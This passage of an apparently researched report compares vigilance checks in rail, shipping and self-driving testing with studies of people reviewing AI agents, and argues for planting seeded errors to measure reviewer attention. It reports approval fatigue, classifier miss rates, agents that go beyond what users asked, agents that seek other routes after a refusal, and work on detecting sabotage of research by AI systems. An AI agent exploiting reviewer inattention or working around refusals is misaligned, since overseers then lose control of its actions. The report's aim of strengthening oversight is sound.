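After Beckwith, Pacific National's investigators recommended alerts at random intervals, a combination of actions to answer them, and equipment that detects drowsiness. The company had introduced none of these changes by the time of the Jumperkine collision. BHP, which ran the Port Hedland trains, later proposed random intervals and a limit on resetting the device the same way each time.

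Random intervals prevent drivers from gaming a check by anticipating it. Haworth and colleagues found that, because the interval was fixed, drivers commonly pressed the button before the light came on and so never had to look at it. The Jumperkine locomotive allowed any number of early presses, but an Australian standard allows no more than one in a row.

Early pressing does not explain these accidents. The Jumperkine driver seldom pressed early. At Port Hedland, the sound began 75 seconds into each cycle and the driver pressed the button 3 to 5 seconds later, apparently in response to the sound. A sound at an unpredictable moment might well have produced the same reflex. A regulator in New South Wales made this argument in 2006, and the ATSB knows of no study that has compared fixed and random intervals.

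Varying the required action is a more direct remedy because the driver can't rely on a single practised movement, but it still doesn't require the driver to look at the signals.

Progress has been slow. In 1997 the US rail regulator told the NTSB that it had begun developing a modification to stop drivers resetting the devices while dozing. In Britain, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) noted in *Collision between two freight trains at Loversall Carr Junction* (2023) that the industry was still considering an earlier recommendation on detecting when drivers lose attention.

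Other equipment can also defeat the check unintentionally. In 2014 two freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, after the crew of one fell asleep. The NTSB found that a device that sounded the horn automatically had kept the vigilance device from operating. It also concluded that positive train control, which can stop a train automatically before it passes a red signal, would have prevented the accident. The line at Jumperkine had no such system. Where a railway can install one, it protects more than a better vigilance button would because it works even when the driver is asleep.

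### Ships with the watch alarm switched off

A bridge watch alarm does a similar job at sea, but it alerts a second person instead of stopping the ship. When the alarm is switched on, the officer on watch has to reset it every few minutes, or it shows a light and then sounds on the bridge. If the officer still doesn't respond, it sounds in the cabin of the master or another officer.

In accident reports, the watch alarm is often off. The *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), from Malta's marine investigators (MSIU), describes one such case. In October 2024 the cargo ship's chief officer sent his lookout on a safety check, then fell asleep in his chair with the watch alarm off. The master came to the bridge at 6:50 in the morning to find other alarms ringing and the ship 1.5 nautical miles off course, heading for the Danish coast. He corrected the course in time.

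The crew of the *BBC Marmara*, which ran aground off Scotland in 2021 while the watchkeeper slept, considered the alarm "an inconvenient distraction" and often disabled it. The Maritime Executive's *Watch Officer Was Sleeping and Likely Drunk as Cargo Ship Grounds* reports that they also falsified the log to show a lookout who was not there. Their complaint is understandable, since an officer who is awake has to answer the alarm throughout the watch and gets nothing in return. But if officers can switch the alarm off, it may be off when one of them falls asleep.

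Leaving control of the alarm switch to the master solves only part of the problem. When the *Ruyter* ran aground in Northern Ireland in 2017, the master was on watch but had left the bridge empty. According to *Grounding of general cargo vessel Ruyter* (2018), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), the alarm could have alerted the chief officer but was off.

Other reports describe alarms that sounded or should have sounded:

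- On the *Lysblink Seaways*, an officer who had drunk half a litre of rum was able to reset a radar alarm that sounded every six minutes. The bridge watch alarm was off, as Seatrade Maritime's *Yo ho ho and half a bottle of rum* reports.
- On the *Fri Ocean*, the navigation alarms were too quiet to wake the sleeping officer, and the watch alarm was probably not in use, according to MAIB (2013).
- On a ship that ran aground near the Scottish island of Islay, the captain and chief mate told investigators that the watch alarm was on. The report, published by Latvia's investigation bureau, TAIIB, concludes that it had apparently failed or that someone had set it incorrectly.

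MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) comes closest to counting accidents in which the watch alarm was disabled. Of the 81 investigations the agency had completed since June 2009 into ships that ran aground or hit something, 20 involved a lone watchkeeper at night or in poor visibility, a disabled watch alarm, or both. This does not show how many of the 20 ships had disabled the alarm. It also does not show how much more dangerous a ship is with the alarm off, because nobody knows how many ships sail that way without an accident.

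### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A camera inside the car had filmed the operator looking away, but nobody was checking the video. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the company came to rely on one person's attention.

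The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because of technical conflicts with Uber's system. Uber had also programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, partly to let the operator take over.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including 26.5 seconds straight on her first pass along that stretch of road. On her second pass, she looked down for about five seconds, looked up one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time.

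Uber had trained the operator for three weeks, and she had completed the route 73 times with the automation on. For about five months, the company had been sending out one operator per car instead of two. The NTSB points out that a second person can spot hazards and serve as a reminder to the first to keep watching.

Supervisors rarely watched the video from the cars, and usually only after someone reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, and Uber had recently rewarded her for good performance. The penalty for using a phone was severe, but deterrence also requires a reasonable chance of getting caught.

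Uber made several changes before it resumed testing nine months later:

| | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in the car | One | Two |
| Video of the driver | Supervisors rarely reviewed it | A chime sounds after several seconds of looking away, and a supervisor reviews the video |
| Longest time at the wheel | 10 hours | 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off during automated driving | On |
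| Top speed in testing | 45 miles per hour | 25 miles per hour |

The new camera system triggers a response based on what it measures. The NTSB concluded that the camera and the second operator began to address the oversight failures. No one can tell how much the camera contributed, because Uber made all its changes at once and limited its tests to a one-mile loop. Private owners have learned to work around similar reminders, but they have no supervisor reviewing the video.

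Turning the Volvo's automatic braking back on may have mattered more than any of the attention checks. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's own braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of them and slowed it to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

### Tests that people took for real attacks

A realistic test can also cause harm if people respond to it as real. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which warns the United States and Canada of missile attacks, indicated a massive Soviet strike. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains that data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers.

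The false attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber force. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

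According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack was testing the computers when its output somehow reached the regular display. Newspapers reported instead that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. After four months, investigators still could not reproduce the failure. In a letter to the head of the Air Force, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

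The incident shows what can happen when a convincing imitation of an emergency runs on the equipment used for real ones, although NORAD had not planted the data to check whether its staff were alert. NORAD responded by spending $16 million on a separate test centre so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system.

NORAD also tested its communication lines by regularly sending messages in the format of a missile warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The following June, a faulty component replaced some of the zeros with other digits, so the messages reported a mass attack. Bomber crews started their engines before commanders confirmed that the warning sensors showed nothing unusual. Three days later, the same fault caused another false alert while NORAD was testing the system. NORAD then switched to test messages that did not resemble a warning.

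A planted threat image caused a similar problem at Atlanta's airport in April 2006. A screener saw what looked like an explosive on her X-ray screen and pressed the button that should have revealed a test. AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown* reports that nothing happened, so she called her supervisor. Staff searched the bags by hand and found nothing. They then evacuated the airport, according to Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006). The checkpoints stayed closed for two hours because the software had failed to display its usual message, "This is a test".

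The screener and her colleagues were right to treat the image as real, since nothing had told them it was planted.

The opposite mistake, taking a real event for a test, could be much worse. If an employer plants enough faults to raise the share of faulty items from 0.1 to 10 percent, about 99 percent of the faults a reviewer sees will be tests. A reviewer who assumes that every fault is a test will nearly always be right, but may be slow to act on a real one. False alarms can have a similar effect on a whole organisation. After the 1979 incident, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

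### Keeping tests apart from live action

A planted fault must look real to the reviewer, so its label has to be hidden from the reviewer but readable by the rest of the system. The label should also be hard to lose. NORAD's line checks differed from a real warning only in a few digits, so one faulty component was enough to make a test look like an attack warning. A separate marker that every connected system checked before acting would have been safer.

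Complete isolation, as in NORAD's test centre, is impossible when checks are meant to keep people alert during real work. The employer can still prevent people's responses to a check from having real consequences. If the engineer in the earlier example approves a planted command to delete live records, the command must not run. If the engineer spots it and calls the security team, the team must be able to find out that it was a test before shutting anything down. At Atlanta, the planted image existed only in the software, but the people responding to it could still close the airport.

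The employer should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer has responded, before anyone else acts on that response. Revealing it earlier would spoil the measurement. Atlanta's screeners depended on a message from the same software that had planted the image, so a single fault caused the scare and hid the reason for it. A separate record of tests would give supervisors a backup to check. If that fails too, staff should treat the image as real, since closing an airport for two hours does far less harm than letting a bomb through.

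## Studies of people reviewing the work of AI agents

People check the work of AI agents mainly through permission prompts, before the agent acts, and code review, after it has written code. In code review, the agent submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to add them to a project, and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections. Most research on how well people do these checks dates from 2026. Several studies planted known faults, but mainly to measure how many of the faults people would catch, not to keep people alert.

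### Why people approve nearly every prompt

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. It describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports an approval rate of 97 percent.

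A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If one command in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them. Comparing commands with plans is more informative. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to object to some of what the agent proposes. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and the commands that carry out an approved plan should seldom need rejecting. The gap between the two rejection rates, 3 and 39 percent, therefore probably overstates how much less attention users pay to commands.

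*I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a small study that observed software engineers working with an agent, found that they thought hardest while the agent was planning. Once it began writing code and running tools, the volume of information overwhelmed them, and they relied on the easiest ways to check that the task was finished.

Approval prompts also contain less information than plans do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so approving it allows everything in the script to run. The study examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user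 had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups.

Many people switch the prompts off, as ships' officers do with the bridge watch alarm. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

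Asking more often may not help the users who remain. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires a little with every request, and finds that a system that asks about more actions can produce worse outcomes than one that asks about fewer. This result comes from a model, not from observing people, and depends on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire.

### One dangerous command in each session

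Anthropic's August 2026 post describes the largest test of permission prompts so far. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The change affected only what the tester saw, so approving the prompt did no harm.

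Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", an AI model that decides whether to block each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
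| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier caught alone. The testers caught 5 percent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, so the testers added less than their overall catch rate would predict.

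The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not say how many testers reached 50 prompts before the swap or whether the swap was timed at random. If the testers who got that far were the ones who clicked fastest, they might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

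The post does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity (d′) cannot be calculated. If they refused 3 percent, the rate at which users reject prompts in general, their d′ would be only about 0.8. A low d′ could mean that testers did not read the command, or that they read it but did not recognise the danger. Someone new to a project, for example, may not know which files matter.

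The unfamiliar setting could have raised or lowered the result. Testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. For these testers, the 13.6 percent figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, but it may be well off for engineers working on their own systems.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. In the post, it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans, partly because fewer interruptions let the agent work for longer. The company chose the dangerous commands, and clearly dangerous ones may be easier for its classifier to catch than the ambiguous cases that arise in practice. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier had missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user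 wanted. It had wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff.

Records of real use also favour the classifier, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

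Both comparisons provide little evidence about a person who reads every command. Anthropic wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment suggests that this advice will work only if something makes reviewers read more closely than the testers did.

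Planted commands might make testers more attentive, but the experiment did not test this. It used swapped prompts only to measure attention. Each tester saw one without warning, and no group had seen others earlier or knew to expect them.

### What a fuller prompt can change

A reviewer cannot catch a fault that the approval prompt does not show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoices.

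To see what would help, the researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also gave the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated the combined effect of the earlier steps in one place, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The last two columns give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the pooled results.

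| Prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Sound requests refused | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Instructions and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Stated consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Fuller prompts seem to have made people both better at telling unsafe requests from sound ones and more willing to refuse. With only 20 people in each group, the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain. After adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Fuller prompts also take longer to answer. Someone who answers 100 a day would spend about 55 minutes on the fullest version and 27 on the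 shortest. The experiment was too short to show whether people would keep reading the prompts.

Even with the shortest prompt, people refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The prevalence effect may partly explain the difference, since half of the requests were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers encountered one planted command in a whole session. The two studies also differed in their tasks, their participants and how obvious the faults were.

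Faults were also common in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action blocked 60 percent of these seven.

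In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left the rest to the person. This raised the share of prompts for actions that went beyond the task from 39 to 70 percent. Signal detection theory predicts that people will refuse more readily when that share is higher, but they blocked only 54 percent. They saw only ten prompts each, and nobody told them what they had wrongly approved, so they may not have noticed that the share was high. Many would also have disagreed that some of these actions were wrong, since 88 percent of the first group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

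A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Although they had asked to be consulted, they approved 67 percent of the prompted actions that went beyond the task. Their refusals and their "never" rules together blocked only 40 percent of such actions. Some of these people joined after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

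Warnings can help a little. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that 8.6 percent of people using compromised agents noticed a problem after a single warning at the start, compared with 20 percent with a constant reminder and 25 percent with alerts that interrupted them. However, the paper gives inconsistent group sizes.

### Hidden defects in finished code

Reviewers of finished code have more time and can run tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether reviewers use these advantages. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a hidden defect that the checks missed. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

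Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required checks, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. One hidden defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In five cases participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant, much like the students in Berlin who opened the right readings and misremembered them.

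In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The researchers also tried a version of driver monitoring. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing, but neither reliably predicted who would find the defect. Time was more informative. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, and typed for a smaller share of that time. Finding and repairing a defect takes time, so this does not show that making people wait would help.

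#### After a visible failure

The experiment also resembles a staged failure, because participants sometimes met a hidden defect after a visible one. They fixed 39 percent of hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40 percent of those that came after it. For the later defects, the rate differed according to what came between the visible failure and the hidden defect.

| When the hidden defect came | Hidden defects fixed |
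|---|---|
| Immediately after the visible failure | 12 of 24 |
| After the visible failure and one correct task | 1 of 11 |

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people look harder, and that a single success undoes this effect. They call the evidence suggestive because only six people had a correct task in between. The two rows also add up to 13 fixed defects, one fewer than the overall rate of 40 percent implies.

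There are other reasons for doubt. If the effect of a failure just wore off, people should have returned to their usual rate of about 39 percent, but they dropped to 9 percent. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 75 percent of attempts at the easiest task and 8 percent at the hardest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but the small number of attempts limits how well they could adjust. Finally, everyone had encountered a visible failure in the first round, so in the second round even the hidden defects counted as coming "before" a failure came after an earlier one.

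The effect of one wrong diagnosis in the Berlin experiments lasted longer than the effect of the defect in the programming study. This may be because the automatic checks in the programming study revealed the defect, so participants could have concluded that the checks would catch the next one too.

#### After seeing their results

The larger improvement came between rounds, when the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In the second round they were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were more often relevant to the task, and they recognised the defect in 54 percent of cases, up from 31 percent.

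This is the most encouraging result for the idea that feedback on known faults can improve reviewing. But every participant saw the results, so practice could explain some of the gain. Participants may also have realised that they were taking a test. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". An employer might welcome the same suspicion at work, but it could fade over months even if it lasts through a single session. The paper also does not report how often participants in the second round suspected correct code.

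Hidden defects can also serve as attention checks while someone is still writing code. For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests single lines of code, and made it occasionally suggest a wrong one, such as counting down where the student needed to count up. They did not warn the 55 students. Students who more often pressed Tab to accept suggestions failed more of the checks. The correlation was strong (0.73), but part of it is automatic, because someone who accepts nearly every suggestion will also accept the wrong ones. Failing the checks was only weakly related to how well the finished program worked, perhaps because students could correct a bad line later. Like Anthropic's swapped prompt, these checks measured attention, and the study did not test whether they improved it.

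*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that its prominent green ticks reassured people even when a requirement had been confirmed by mistake.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

All of these experiments lasted hours at most. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used public records of code review to look for changes over about seven months of 2025 in *Habituation at the Gate*. They followed 400 people through a total of 11,429 reviews. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents.

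The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 28 to 42 percent, while the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Fifty-two percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains why reviewers approved more of the agents' pull requests over time. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, and the agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so later ones were not obviously easier to review. The reviewers did not simply become more lenient with everyone. In January, people approved 31 percent of agents' pull requests and 38 percent of those written by humans in the same projects. By June, the approval rate was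 10 percentage points higher for agents than for humans.

Reviewers may instead have learned, correctly, that the agents deserved more trust. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the study didn't measure the quality of their code. If the code improved, careful reviewers would approve more of it and comment less, which matches the records. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely adjusted their trust would have kept inspecting as closely as before. But the number of comments measures how many problems reviewers raised rather than how carefully they read. The comparison with human code doesn't rule out this explanation either, because developers may have begun giving agents the easier work and keeping the harder work.

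The median time between submission and review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the wait before anyone opens a pull request, so the increase probably reflects longer queues more than slower reading. A growing workload could itself lead people to approve more.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Approval rose more consistently with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date, but for any one reviewer the two increase together. The share of approved changes that later turned out to be faulty would be better evidence of whether reviewers had become careless. If that share rose along with approvals, they had, but if it held steady or fell, their trust was probably justified. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting errors, which could reveal carelessness sooner.

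### Finding errors with an AI assistant

Some work is too long for even an attentive reviewer to check fully. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that carries out scientific research and tested how well people could find errors in one of its papers. They altered the paper so that it misrepresented results in the agent's code or records. Eight reviewers had up to an hour to find errors. Four received the paper and the code. The other four also received the agent's complete records and an "audit agent", a second AI that could search the records and answer questions about them.

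| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four reviewers without the audit agent found one planted error in total. They knew that their job was to find errors, so a reminder to pay attention would hardly have helped. They lacked the time or the means to compare the paper's claims with a large body of code.

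The study is very small, and Queen and colleagues were testing their own tool. Reported errors that did not match a planted one may still have been real, since the paper could have contained other mistakes. The reviewers with the audit agent also had records that the others lacked. In a separate test without human reviewers, an audit agent picked out altered claims almost perfectly when it had the records, but did poorly when it had only the report.

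That separate test also raises the question of how much the human reviewers contributed, as in Anthropic's experiment, where people added six catches to the classifier's 937. Queen and colleagues cannot answer it because they did not have an audit agent review the altered paper alone. But in one session, the audit agent flagged an inconsistency in the statistics, then withdrew the objection after the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper.

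## Designing seeded errors for reviewers of AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi propose that employers regularly plant known errors, or "canaries", in an AI agent's output. A reviewer who missed one would take a break, move to other work or retrain. No study has yet tested whether this would make reviewers catch more real errors.

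Mitchell and colleagues treat canaries mainly as a way to measure attention. In their list of remedies, canaries support a reviewer's judgement only indirectly, by triggering something else such as retraining. In support, they cite two airport studies of threat image projection, which are good evidence about measurement but weak evidence about alertness. Unlike asking people to watch for their own fatigue, canaries still work when a reviewer is too tired to notice being tired.

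Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) had already worked out a similar procedure in more detail in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes an AI system give advice that is worse than what the user would have decided alone, then checks whether the user follows it. Hunter and colleagues compare the drills to simulated phishing and expect that companies could run them in-house or hire specialists to do so.

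There seems to be no public account of an employer that plants errors to test reviewers of AI agents, although a company could do so without announcing it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI companies measure how often their oversight catches an AI system that has been told to sabotage research. This test would cover a company's people and software together, in a sealed copy of its systems, and would not keep anyone alert from day to day. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, asks employers to give reviewers dedicated time, training and the authority to halt an agent, but does not mention planted errors.

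European law doesn't require them either. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. These overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on it. The article doesn't require testing whether they resist that tendency. Hunter and colleagues think reliance drills could help a company show that it complies. An agent that tidies a company's file storage would probably not count as high-risk, so the rule might not apply to the engineer in the earlier example.

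### Choosing the seeds

The best seeds are faults that real agents have made and real reviewers have missed. An employer can collect these from incident reports and later audits. Faults that reviewers caught are easier to find, but they are the kind people notice. The difference between caught and missed faults may grow. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people overlook.

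Artificial faults can greatly overstate how well a reviewer catches real ones. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five AI models as code reviewers on 100 bugs inserted by software and 50 real bug fixes. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of bugs found with the share of warnings that were correct. The best model scored 0.847 on the inserted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. People may not show the same gap, but an employer should check for it before trusting a high score on seeded errors.

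An AI model can write many seeded errors. When Hunter and colleagues instructed one to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, it named the wrong heart condition for a patient whose symptoms it usually diagnosed correctly. An expert still has to confirm that each seed is wrong, which can be difficult. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who labelled 125 agent actions. One labelled 87 safe and another only 45. If human reviewers disagree this much, many risky actions make poor seeds, because a reviewer who approves one has not clearly made a mistake. Two experts should therefore agree on each seed independently, although this excludes the closest judgement calls.

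The seeds should also vary in kind and difficulty. Missing an obvious error is stronger evidence of inattention than missing a subtle one. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check financial briefs that contained one wrong figure. When it checked at least one line, it caught 89 percent of figures copied from the wrong company but only 44 to 67 percent of other kinds of error. A reviewer's score could therefore change just because the mix of seeds changed, so an employer who wants to compare scores across months has to keep the mix constant.

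Some seeds should be actions that the agent has permission to take but that nobody asked for, a problem that software practitioners describe in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Others should be errors that leave the output looking right. Data & Society describes a biologist who checks an agent's analysis of how a fly walks by looking at a graph to see whether the left and right legs alternate. If the agent passes data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one, every label can shift by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible. Seeding this error would show whether the reviewer ever checks anything besides the graph.

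### How many to plant

If a team reviews 1,000 actions a day, adding seeded errors at a rate of 3 percent means 30 more reviews, which take 15 minutes at half a minute each. The airport in the four-year study had about the same rate.

The earlier formula for the best cut-off gives a rough idea of what that time could achieve. The table assumes a sensitivity (d′) of 2, seeds that nobody can recognise as seeds, and reviewers who mind missing a seed as much as a real fault. It allows half a minute for each extra review and five minutes for each sound action a reviewer rejects.

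| Real faults in 1,000 actions | Caught without seeds | Caught with 30 seeds | Extra false rejections | Time spent per extra fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 5 | 14 minutes |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 3 | 2¼ hours |

With 20 real faults a day, seeding is worthwhile if a missed fault takes more than 14 minutes to fix. With one real fault a day, the team would catch an extra one only every four or five days, so each catch would have to save more than 2¼ hours. Catching deleted customer records would easily save that much time, but catching a badly named file would not. The true gain is probably smaller, because people in the laboratory shifted their cut-off by only about half as much as the formula predicts.

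The number of seeds also determines how precisely a score measures one reviewer's performance. If someone catches 8 of 10 seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent, so they could catch nearly every error or miss more than half. The last column below assumes that ten reviewers share the 30 daily seeds equally.

| Seeds caught | 95% confidence interval | Working days needed |
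|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | 3 to 4 |
| 24 of 30 | 61% to 92% | 10 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 33 |
| 240 of 300 | 75% to 84% | 100 |

Scoring one reviewer precisely takes months, and the reviewer may improve or get worse in that time. The team as a whole sees 30 seeded errors every day, so its score can show a general decline much sooner.

### From planting to feedback

After each real action, the software should have an independent 3 percent chance of adding a seeded error, so that reviewers can't learn when to relax. The gaps between seeded errors then average 33 actions, but about one in 20 is longer than 100.

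Drills should have exceptions for emergencies. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager could time drills to avoid emergencies, or that some doctors could suspend drills when the risk is too high. They would never run a drill in live nuclear command, where it is too dangerous for an AI system to mislead anyone. Openly suspending seeded errors during an emergency also lets reviewers know that every fault they see is real.

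A seeded command should exist only on the reviewer's screen. The agent never issues it, so nothing runs if the reviewer approves it. The agent should not learn of the reviewer's answer either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to reach their goal when a user refuses permission, so a refusal could set the agent working on something nobody wanted. Developers should also keep approved seeded commands out of the agent's training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat careless approvals as signs of success, the agent may learn to produce work that is easy to skim.

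Seeded errors in finished code are harder to contain, because a reviewer needs to be able to run the code. The employer can put the error in a disposable copy of the project and set the software to block merges from that copy. Someone should still check afterwards that no one has used the faulty version elsewhere.

As soon as the reviewer responds to a seeded error, the system should reveal that it was seeded and explain what was wrong. If the reviewer rejects an action that was not seeded, the system should tell them so and send the action for investigation, so that nobody assumes it is safe because it was not a test.

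### Records and responses to misses

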